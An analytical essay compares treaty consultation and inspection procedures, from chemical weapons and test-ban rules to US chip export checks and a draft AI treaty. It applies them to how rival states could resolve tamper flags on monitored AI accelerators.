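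### Thirty votes out of 51

States also disagreed about the voting rule. Some wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead only if enough members voted for it. China insisted on a green light with a two-thirds majority, or 34 of the Council's 51 members. The chair of the talks proposed a simple majority, or 26.

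China then offered to accept three fifths. The United States was already losing India from the treaty and did not want to lose China too, so it agreed with China on 30 votes. Johnson calls this the only substantive change to the chair's final draft.

Under this rule, unlike the chemical weapons one, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so 22 members can block an inspection by doing nothing. The test-ban treaty favours inspectors more once they have started work. They must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of approval, and can then continue unless a majority of all members votes to stop them.

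### The clause and the testing statements of 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start nuclear testing on an equal basis" with Russia and China. It was unclear what kind of testing he meant. The European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) reports that Russian officials said they would be ready to resume testing if the United States did. The United States has accused Russia and China of breaking the test ban with very small explosions, and Russia has made similar accusations against the United States.

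None of these governments can invoke the 48-hour deadline or demand an inspection until the treaty enters into force. Signatories already receive data from the sensors, but the data may not officially be used to verify compliance before then, according to *Commentary on National Implementation Measures for On-site Inspections* (Tabassi, Lampalzer and colleagues, 2013).

Even if the treaty were in force, these accusations would be hard to resolve. According to Chalmers and Wingo, inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion above about 100 tons, but the alleged tests may have been much smaller. The governments may also disagree about what the treaty bans. The United States says the treaty bans any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, but it isn't clear that every state accepts this definition. A government with a looser definition could honestly reply within 48 hours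 that it had complied.

The European Leadership Network proposes that China, Russia and the United States tell each other about experiments that stay below this threshold and visit each other's test sites, both of which they could do without the treaty. Private diplomacy has also delayed a test. In the mid-1990s the United States approached India about signs that it was preparing one, and India held off until 1998.

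## Procedures already used or drafted for AI chips

No treaty on AI chips is in force, but the United States already has a procedure for checking on chips it has exported. It restricts sales of the most advanced chips, and officials visit foreign buyers to check that they have the chips and are using them as promised. If a visit doesn't settle this, the government can record that without accusing the buyer of a violation. Researchers have also drafted procedures for an international agreement, including a full treaty text with deadlines.

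### How an end-use check works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is responsible for these visits, known as end-use checks. A pre-license check, made before an export, tests whether the buyer is genuine and reliable. A post-shipment verification, made afterwards, tests whether the goods are where they should be. In a data centre, for example, officials could ask to see the servers listed on the export papers and records of any that the buyer had passed on.

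The rules cover all goods under these export controls, not only chips. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, the government's online text of the rules as of August 2026, gives three examples of a failed check: the buyer cannot show what happened to the goods, officials cannot find or contact the buyer, or the host government does not cooperate. BIS may then add the buyer to its Unverified List. A listing means that BIS could not confirm the buyer's legitimacy and reliability for reasons outside the US government's control, not that the buyer broke the law.

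A listed buyer can still receive American goods, but under stricter conditions. Exporters can no longer ship to it under licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let them send some controlled goods without applying for a licence. If a shipment needs no licence, the buyer must first sign a statement that gives the end use, end user and destination country and promises not to divert the goods. The buyer also agrees to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the previous five years. BIS therefore gets specific written claims that it can test later, whereas a request to a government under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention may produce only an empty reply.

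A company that keeps officials out, withholds information or lies to them risks being put on the Entity List, a harsher measure. The list names parties that Washington considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to send them the goods covered by their listing. In a 2013 rule, BIS explained that checks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the buyer's cooperation, and that it had used the Unverified List in such cases.

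The distinction is less clear in practice because BIS may also use the Unverified List when it has too little evidence for the Entity List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*. A listed company could be a suspect or merely hard to find, and outsiders cannot tell which. But the list is not limited to companies in rival countries. Of the 18 parties added in April 2025, six were in Finland, five in China, one in Italy and one in the United Kingdom, according to Mondaq's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons From the Unverified List*.

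### Getting off the list, and the sixty-day policy

A listed party can ask BIS in writing to take it off the list. Under the regulation, BIS will do so once it has verified the party by completing a check. If the host government prevents the check, BIS may accept another form of verification. A senior enforcement official decides, and BIS offers no further appeal.

BIS does remove entities from the Unverified List. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) reports that the rule adding those 31 also removed nine Chinese entities, because BIS had managed to check them and was satisfied that they were genuine. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe another rule, in which BIS took seven parties off the list after clearing them and moved one to the Entity List.

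On 7 October 2022, the day BIS removed those nine Chinese entities from the list, it also announced a policy for governments that prevent checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that if a host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

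At least 120 days therefore pass between the request and the start of the harsher listing. That is slow compared with the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an answer, and a buyer could move many chips in 120 days. But the policy sets a known consequence for each further period without an answer, which the convention does not.

BIS later removed 33 parties at once after successful checks. Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, said in BIS's announcement that this showed the "concrete benefit companies receive when they or a host government cooperates". The removals fit the idea that deadlines produce cooperation, though some of the checks might have taken place anyway. The nine removals of October 2022 don't support that idea, because BIS had completed those checks before it announced the policy.

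A fair objection is that the policy punishes companies for what their governments do. A Chinese cloud provider might be willing to open its server room and still be put on the Entity List because a ministry would not schedule the visit. The provision for another form of verification reduces this risk, but BIS decides whether to use it. The pressure on companies is also deliberate, since a firm losing suppliers has a strong reason to lobby its government. In a treaty between two states, the same method would work only if each had something the other's companies needed.

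The deadlines come from an official's memorandum. The regulation itself contained neither in August 2026, so a later administration could drop them without rewriting it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) records 143 additions to the BIS Entity List in 2025 but no additions or removals in the first half of 2026, so no company can have been moved to the list in those six months, regardless of how its government handled checks.

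### The chip-location bill

End-use checks cover only the sites officials have time to visit. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Smuggling on this scale is why Congress wants chips to help report their own location.

The Chip Security Act would require this for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. It was close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for including chip bills in the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders expected to publish the defence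 bill within days.

The version that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows how such a law could handle anomalies, although the final wording may differ. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be a periodic audit at the buyer's site, a periodic statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, or a location check by ping.

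To ping a chip, a trusted server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 km away. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A ping can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, provided nobody has extracted its signing key, but a failed ping cannot show that the chip has gone to China.

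Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still where it may lawfully be, or when there is evidence of tampering. But the rule would have to give them "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. A company could then fix a broken network link before it had to report anything, and if it did report the failure, the report would mean only that the chip's location was unconfirmed. The text does not specify how long the company would have.

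Huizenga's June text has a weaker duty to report than the version a House committee passed in March. Under the March version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the final rule "includes" the duty, while under the June text it "may include" it. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the audits are just "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date could put chips back in time. IAEA inspectors avoid this problem at nuclear sites by giving only two hours' notice when they ask to see another building.

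The bill does not include the draft treaty's rule that operators must switch off chips whose use nobody can verify. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. A company that broke the reporting rule would face penalties under export law, but the unresponsive chip could keep running. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill that would go further by requiring advanced chips to have an operating licence, which would be checked before they could connect.

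The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in March 2026 that the tracking rules were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, but a later announcement by Nvidia supports his account. Faisal reports that on 30 November the company said customers outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

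An American law of this kind would do little to create a procedure that China could accept. It would apply only to exported chips, and Huizenga's text expressly excludes those inside the United States. It would also give China no right to ask about American data centres. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A US-Chinese agreement could borrow the hardware and the repair period, but would have to apply them in both countries.

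### The draft treaty's five-day answer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a draft treaty of this two-sided kind. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run the monitoring.

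The table shows the draft's consultation procedure, from Articles X to XII.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A party tells another of its concern and copies in the Director-General and the Council | None | The party with the concern |
| The other party acknowledges the concern | 36 hours | The party questioned |
| The other party provides clarification | 5 days | The party questioned |
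| The Council helps to settle the matter, and may ask the technical body for documents, closed meetings and advice | None | The Council |
| Challenge inspection | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call | The Council, by consensus |
| Finding of a violation, followed by extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | None | The Council |
| "Protective Actions", including force | None | Any party, with a review by the Council afterwards |

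The procedure covers "ambiguous situations" as well as possible noncompliance, so a party can ask about a tamper flag without alleging a breach. The drafters adapted the deadline from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved it to five days because digital developments spread quickly. They add that even five days may be too long. They do not specify whether the five days begin with the question or with the acknowledgement, so an answer could be due five or six and a half days after the question.

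It also omits the convention's requirement that the information be sufficient to answer the doubt. If the reply is poor, the party that asked can go to the Council but has no particular standard to cite.

Under Article XI, the Council sees every question from the start. This makes little difference between the United States and China, since the two of them make up the Council. But two smaller parties could not settle a trivial matter without both of them watching, whereas paragraph 2 of the chemical weapons procedure would let them settle it privately. The draft also allows inspectors on site at monitored data centres, who would presumably deal with most technical queries before anyone invoked Article XI.

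Other articles would help with a silent accelerator. Under Article V, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may destroy a chip without supervision. State B therefore could not scrap the accelerator and then say that the evidence was gone.

The same article requires a party to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip, even within its own country, and the technical body must approve the move. This could make the five-day deadline for an explanation hard to meet, a problem the draft doesn't mention. If State B wanted to send the failed accelerator to a laboratory, the chip might not leave the building until nine days after the explanation was due. The article makes an exception for safety or security emergencies, but a routine fault would hardly qualify. Either laboratory staff would have to examine the chip on site, or State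 B would have to give a provisional reply within five days and a full answer by a later date.

### Either government could block an inspection

Article X explicitly models its challenge inspection on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires its own Council to reach consensus before an inspection can start. With only the United States and China on that Council, either could block any inspection of its own data centres or an ally's, and every new member would add another veto.

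The draft could not copy the convention's rule that keeps the accuser and the accused out of the vote, because if the United States asked to inspect a Chinese site, nobody would be left to vote. One solution would be to make each inspection a right that needs no vote. The draft already guards against overuse by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. That limit would matter a great deal if inspections were automatic, but under the consensus rule it adds very little protection for the United States or China, because either can refuse any inspection.

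The draft's timetable is good once the Council has agreed to an inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may inspect people and vehicles that leave. But the 24 hours start only when the Council calls for the inspection, and the Council has no deadline for deciding. If China were the suspect, it would learn of the request as a Council member and could empty the building before voting.

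The inspected party must also approve the inspectors. This may be harmless if approval means agreeing on a list of names in advance, which the technical body is supposed to help with. But if a party can remove people from the list later, as Iran did with experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023, approval becomes another way to delay.

The past choices of China and the United States do not show that they would accept only a veto over inspections. Both have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which neither may refuse a challenge inspection. In the test-ban talks, China insisted that inspections should need a positive vote, but it settled for 30 votes out of 51, which gave no government a veto. Still, both powers may be unwilling to join an agreement that lets a rival into their most sensitive data centres without their consent, which is a reason to keep the consensus rule. The drafters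 say that their decision-making rules reflect geopolitical realities, and China's insistence on a positive vote supports them.

The draft relies less on challenge inspections than the chemical weapons treaty does, because declared data centres would have continuous monitoring. If the technical body decides that it cannot verify how the chips there are used, they must be switched off. This requires no vote, but Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. Read literally, it would let China cancel an order to switch off Chinese chips. Exempting such orders from the veto, at least for a limited time, could fix this.

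### What one state could do alone

Article XII requires much less procedure before the use of force than Article X requires before an inspection. If there is credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, artificial superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) in violation of the agreement, any party may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions without a prior vote. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

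The draft sets conditions for such action. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement naming its targets and what would end the action. Other parties agree not to retaliate if the action meets the conditions. The Council reviews each action, but if the consensus rule also applies to that review, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

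A single tamper flag would fall far short of this threshold, but a series of them could be dangerous. Suppose several hundred accelerators at one Chinese site stopped reporting within a month, the explanations were weak and China vetoed an inspection. The United States would then have no agreed way to find out more, but it could cite a treaty article to argue for an attack. China could make the same argument about an American site. An inspection would be the obvious way to avoid a choice between remaining uncertain and attacking, which is a strong reason to make inspections easier to start than Protective Actions.

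The drafters answer that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that clear rules deter violations and limit abuse. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. Governments would be more likely to wait if the Council also had a deadline. The drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes made the remaining doubts about Iran's programme harder to resolve, because inspectors lost access to the bombed sites.

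### Inspections that need no accuser

A proposal from Uppsala University would remove the accusation from the procedure. For *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties at a research event in April 2026. They found that two-party treaties nearly always rely on the parties' own inspectors. Treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-party treaties. These institutions also use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly.

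One proposal would create a new organisation with three layers. The first, a monitoring network, would collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with voluntary reports from the machines. In the second, inspectors would visit sites routinely, at a state's request or in response to an anomaly. The third would replace the traditional challenge inspection. An unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

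Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful protector. This argument is only partly convincing for chemical weapons, because a protector would need 31 votes to stop an inspection. Fear of a search that finds nothing probably matters at least as much, and an automatic trigger addresses that fear better. If a formula triggers an inspection and the inspectors find a broken power supply, no government has staked its credibility on the result. Frequent inspections would also make each one less insulting.

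False alarms are the main difficulty. At the failure rate in Lablup's cluster, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would produce about 5,300 silences a year. If each one triggered an inspection, the 20 visits that the draft treaty allows would be used up by the second day. To stay within that limit, the trigger could respond to only about one silence in 260, so it would have to rely on patterns, such as many failures in one hall, rather than on single chips. Disclosing the formula would let a host keep its violations just below the threshold, but keeping it secret might lead the host to suspect that its sites were chosen for political reasons.

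People qualified to judge the alarms that remain are also expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also expect inspection methods to need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A trigger designed for one generation of chips might flag the normal behaviour of the next as an anomaly.

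An AI chip agreement could instead leave more to staff judgment, as the IAEA does. IAEA staff choose which inconsistencies to pursue and can request complementary access without waiting for a government to complain, so they can ignore an obvious fault and follow up a strange one. However, a state can accuse the staff of bias, as Iran has. A formula is easier to defend against that charge. An agreement could combine the two by having the formula open a question automatically and letting staff decide whether it needs a visit.

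Neither a formula nor an inspectorate can force a host to admit inspectors. North Korea refused the IAEA's request for a special inspection, even though the IAEA was a technical body with laboratory evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the access rules, staffing and calibration of the triggers for later work.

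## What the cases share and where they differ

States have used some consultation procedures routinely for decades and have never used others. The table applies the six questions from the opening section to each procedure and adds a column on its use.

| Procedure | What triggers it | Who may start it | Time to answer | Who sees the exchange | Who judges the answer | If no good answer comes | How often used |
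|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions | Any ambiguity | Either government | No limit | The two governments | The two governments | Nothing fixed | Regularly from the 1970s, until Russia called off the session due in November 2022 |
| Chemical weapons: clarification request | A doubt about compliance or a related ambiguity | Any member | 10 days | The two governments, or the whole Council | The state that asked | A second request through the Council, then special sessions | Private use unknown; at least three public disputes since 2021 |
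| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | Possible noncompliance | Any member | Access within 108 hours of the team's arrival | The host and the Council | The Council | The host may not refuse, and the report records obstruction | Never |
| IAEA: questions and complementary access | An inconsistency; at nuclear sites, no doubt needed | Agency staff | 30 days for a clarification; usually 24 hours' notice for access | The state and the agency, later perhaps the Board | Agency staff | No broader conclusion, or a report to the Board | Routinely |
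| IAEA: special inspection | A special report or inadequate information | The agency | No fixed limit | The state and the agency, then the Board | The agency and the Board | Possible noncompliance finding | Twice by 2019 |
| Open Skies commission | Any compliance question or ambiguity | Any member | No limit | All members | All members, by consensus | Nothing fixed | Monthly meetings |
| Biological weapons: consultative meeting | Any problem with the convention | Any member | None for the answer; meeting within 60 days | All members | All members, by consensus if possible | Complaint to the Security Council | Twice, in 1997 and 2022 |
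| Test ban: clarification request | Possible noncompliance | Any member | 48 hours | The two governments, or all members | The state that asked | Council meeting or inspection request | Never; treaty not in force |
| US end-use checks | A planned or completed export | US officials | 60 days before the first listing process | The buyer, the host government and BIS; listings are public | BIS | Unverified List, then Entity List | Routinely |
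| Draft AI treaty | Possible noncompliance or an ambiguous situation | Any party | 5 days | The two parties, the Director-General and the Council | The party that asked, then the Council | Inspection, if the Council agrees by consensus | Never; only a draft |

None of the procedures in regular use requires anyone to allege a breach. Deadlines seem to matter less to whether a procedure gets used, since the US-Soviet commissions and the Open Skies commission worked for years without them. Only the IAEA and BIS can impose consequences for silence without the agreement of other governments.

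These rows are not independent tests. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, observes that negotiators usually start from earlier weapons treaties. The chemical convention's verification system drew on IAEA safeguards, and the test-ban treaty's drew on the chemical convention. Where two rows agree, negotiators may have copied one treaty from the other. A larger sample would help, but the figures Andersson Sundén and colleagues took from 33 treaties describe how parties arranged monitoring, not how often anyone used a clause.

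### Do private questions settle more than public ones?

Britain's private questions about chemical declarations led to corrections, and the START I commission quietly dealt with many small problems. In contrast, the formal cases that Chalmers and Wingo examined produced no clear verdict.

The best counter-example is the end of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) describes how the United States privately raised a suspected Russian violation in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. The treaty's commission did not meet about it until late 2016. The United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017 or publicly explain the alleged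 violation until November 2018. The treaty ended in August 2019.

The dispute was partly factual. Russia could lawfully test a sea-launched or air-launched missile to the banned range from a fixed launcher on land, but it could not then put the same missile on a mobile launcher. The United States said Russia had done this. Russia apparently replied that the two missiles were different. The United States showed its evidence to some NATO allies but never to Russia, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

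Podvig and Woolf think Russia could almost certainly identify the missile anyway, so its complaint about missing details was partly an excuse. Still, the two governments never agreed on the basic facts. They did agree on them in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, which ended in an admission even though it had been public for years. When a charge is serious, showing the accused state the evidence seems to matter more than keeping the dispute private, and New START's rule on broken seals required the evidence to be shown.

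### Do steps started by a technical body get more use?

Comparing the two kinds of step within the chemical convention is fairer than comparing them across two treaties, because the members are the same. If the Secretariat has a doubt during its verification work that it cannot resolve with the state concerned, it must inform the Council, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014). The Secretariat has told the Council about concerns with declarations (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, *Compliance and Enforcement*, 2019), but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

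But a technical body also controls the special inspection, and Revill and colleagues count only two attempts to use it, one at the invitation of the state concerned. Governments, by contrast, routinely flew aircraft over each other's territory under the Open Skies Treaty and sent inspectors to each other's missile bases under START I, without having to explain why they had chosen a particular place.

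The better predictor is therefore whether starting the step implies suspicion. A request for a special inspection means the IAEA finds a state's account inadequate, whereas an Open Skies flight only uses up part of a quota. The proposal for automatic inspections of data centres follows the same logic. Revill and colleagues add that special inspections and challenge inspections have both become more sensitive to request because they have gone unused.

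No procedure in the table lets anyone other than a government or an agency start a step, but an agreement could allow it. Dunworth gives the example of the Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that lets members of the public complain to a compliance committee. UNIDIR has also published essays on tools that weapons treaties might borrow from environmental, public health and trade agreements. A right like the one in the Aarhus Convention would let a data-centre engineer report an opened enclosure directly, but it would also give a hostile intelligence service a way to plant complaints.

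### Do doubts about facts get settled while refusals do not?

The Fordow particles and the Soviet launch-control silos fit this pattern, as does North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors. The pattern has exceptions on both sides. Cuba and the United States both took part in the 1997 meeting about the crop pest, but the cause of the infestation is still unknown. Russia eventually allowed normal flights over Chechnya, but only after the fighting had died down, and Syria opened Dair Alzour only after its government had fallen.

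The generalisation also risks being circular, because no case can count against it if observers relabel every unsettled doubt as a refusal. The IAEA's questions about Varamin, for example, began as doubts about facts. The case came to look like a refusal only because Iran gave no credible answer.

A fairer test uses only what the parties know at the start: whether the doubting side can check the answer, and whether the other side can accept the consequences of telling the truth. Fordow and Varamin differed on both. By that test, a tripped sensor on a chip still in its rack should be easy to resolve. If the operator has already scrapped the chip, resolving the anomaly may be impossible, even if the host is honest.

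### Do procedures fail when the wider relationship fails?

New START's commission stopped meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine. The talks meant to prepare a successor treaty had stopped earlier. According to Podvig (2024), the two delegations met only three times before the United States paused the talks in February 2022. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), a review of more than 35 years of American compliance assessments, finds the same swing from Cold War tension to relaxation and back in Moscow's compliance record. The assessments are Washington's own, which weakens this evidence, because tension may change what Washington is willing to call a violation as well as what Moscow does.

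Several procedures kept working while relations were bad. The New START commission made its annual decisions on telemetry for years after Russia seized Crimea. Members of the Open Skies Treaty settled the Chechnya dispute in 2016, and the IAEA closed the Fordow question in 2023, when Iran was already restricting the agency's inspectors.

Good relations can discourage a government from pressing its question. In the early 1990s, relations between Moscow and the West were unusually good, yet the visits to Russian, British and American biological sites had broken down by 1995. Chalmers and Wingo report a suggestion that Washington and London gave priority to other matters, such as the security of Russia's nuclear weapons, and did not want to risk a fragile relationship over biological weapons.

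Causation also runs both ways. IFSH's *UNIDIR Paper on the History of US-Russian Arms Control Compliance*, a German institute's summary of a Russian analyst's commentary, says that every bilateral dispute has affected arms control as a whole. Some Obama administration officials, for example, realised that no new arms control initiative would win enough support at home until they had resolved the INF dispute.

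Podvig and Woolf conclude that the main factor is how far both governments see arms control as a way to protect their own security. This is plausible but hard to test, because outsiders often infer a government's commitment from how the dispute ended. They can more easily observe whether the suspected state would lose something by letting the dispute drag on. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the Soviet Union risked losing START I. American officials reportedly told the Soviets that the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty while the radar issue remained open.

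### Cases that never become visible

Easy cases tend to end early and in private, so the public record overrepresents hard ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 doubts arise in a year. Technicians close 90, governments quietly close another 7, and 3 become public, one of which ends in a settlement. An outsider would see one success in three, although the procedure closed 98 of the 100 doubts.

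Secrecy can also hide failures. If the side with the doubt gave up or accepted a weak excuse in 10 of the 97 quiet cases, the number of sound settlements would fall to 88, but an outsider would still see one success in three. Nobody outside the governments knows the real proportions for any treaty in the table.

A settlement under START I shows how hard a quiet case can be to judge even when the details come out. The treaty barred parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required a new type to be substantially different. In 2007, Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally have been a violation. It was arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have.

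The United States apparently decided not to pursue the matter. The two missiles looked essentially the same, so the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would help inspectors tell them apart by painting a mark on the RS-24's launcher and attaching a red box to the missile's container. The State Department published the arrangement that December, but the missile never became a formal compliance concern.

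Podvig and Woolf treat the case as a success, since the treaty and its inspections continued. A critic could say that the parties glossed over a violation. Either way, the case weakens Gottemoeller's 2010 statement that no disagreement under START I had become an alleged violation, because Washington could ensure that by choosing not to allege one. Similarly, Revill and colleagues note that the IAEA did not use the term "non-compliance" for safeguards breaches by Egypt and South Korea, so a count of formal findings would miss both cases.

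American complaints are also better known than Soviet ones. While Washington was pressing Moscow over Krasnoyarsk, the Soviets objected to new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit. Stefanovich (2020), in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, considers it important that the complaint never became as prominent as the American one.

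### Manage the problem or punish the violator?

Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about why states break treaties, and the answer affects what a consultation procedure can be expected to do. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), the best-known statement of the "managerial" school, assumes that states generally tend to comply. It does not claim to have measured this. Nobody could say, for example, how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

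They give practical reasons for the assumption. Governments have already shaped a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it, and officials find it less work to follow an existing rule than to reassess its drawbacks every week. When states do fall short, the managerial school mainly blames unclear texts, a lack of capacity, and social or economic changes that governments cannot control. It therefore recommends consultation, technical help and openness. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

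The destruction of chemical weapons fits this account well. The final deadline for the main holders was 29 April 2012. By the end of 2011, Russia had destroyed about 60% of its declared stockpile and the United States about 90%. Libya had stopped work when a heating unit broke down, and sanctions and civil war then hindered repairs. In December 2011, the members agreed on measures for dealing with the late states without finding any of them in noncompliance. Iran objected that the members should have recognised the noncompliance and reported it to the United Nations. Its objection had some merit, since two of the three late states were also among the hardest to punish.

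Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, reply for the "enforcement" school. They accept that states usually comply with treaties, but argue that this is because most treaties require little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, so its performance doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. They call the equivalent of musical difficulty a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

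Their model has two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff if there were no treaty. A country that cheats gains for one period, and then both lose the treaty's benefits while the other retaliates. Cheating does not pay as long as

gain from cheating ≤ benefit per period × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where T is the number of periods of retaliation and δ, set at 0.95, is how much a country values the next period compared with the present one. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs only two periods of retaliation, for which the sum in brackets is about 1.85. If retaliation never ends, the sum is 19, but even that can support a cut of no more than 37.19%. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits, so a deeper treaty needs a heavier punishment.

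The early US-Soviet record supports the enforcement school. Podvig and Woolf say that some of the treaties largely confirmed forces the two sides would probably have chosen anyway, and that both sides already doubted the value of missile defences when they agreed to limit them. The commission that handled so many questions in the 1970s was therefore dealing with agreements that were fairly easy to comply with.

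START I is a harder case for this view. It cut the warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by nearly half and ran for fifteen years without any formal penalties. But each side could have responded to a serious violation by building up its own forces. The political scientist Dai reads Downs and colleagues as showing that the expectation of punishment helped some US-Soviet agreements, even though the texts did not provide for punishment.

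Most weapons treaties combine the two approaches in what Dunworth calls a compliance "ladder". The managerial school explains most of the doubts handled on the lower rungs, such as an undeclared factory or late data, but it explains North Korea's plutonium much less well.

A cap on AI training would be a deep agreement, because it would stop both states from training models they would otherwise train. Little could therefore be inferred from a long record of quiet settlements over failed power supplies about how either state would behave after a deliberate violation. The enforcement school is the better guide to that behavior, and an AI chip agreement would need some penalty for a host that does not answer.

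The tariff model, however, assumes that each country can tell when the other has cheated. Most tamper flags will come from faults, so punishment can deter cheating only if someone first separates the faults from the violations.

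## A consultation procedure for a tamper flag, worked through

A tamper flag does not show whether the cause was a fault or a theft. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a monitoring system for rival states, calls this the attribution problem. The draft calls for the two states to agree on an investigation procedure in advance but does not specify what it should contain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) goes a little further and lists responses of growing severity, from a request for clarification to a precautionary pause.

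Negotiators can use the arms control precedents to turn such a list into a procedure with deadlines. Suppose State A and State B monitor each other's accelerators and have banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A joint inspectorate visits sites, and a commission of the two governments meets in private.

| Step | Borrowed from | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence | Who sees it | If no good answer comes |
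|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic log query | New START's rule on broken seals | Any tamper flag or missed status message | 6 hours | Power, network and door records | Both states' monitoring staff | The chip stays off and step 2 opens |
| 2. Operator's explanation | Chemical weapons clarification requests | Logs that do not show the cause | 10 days | Repair log, photographs, the preserved part | The operator and both technical teams | The chip stays off and step 3 opens |
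| 3. Closed technical commission | US-Soviet and US-Russian commissions | Either team's doubt about the explanation | 10 days | Tests on the part, similar past cases | The two delegations | A visit goes ahead |
| 4. Routine access visit | IAEA complementary access and Open Skies quotas | An open case, or random selection | 3 days, including 24 hours' notice | Chip count, identity checks, the enclosure itself | Inspectors, host and commission | The whole hall goes off and State A may challenge |
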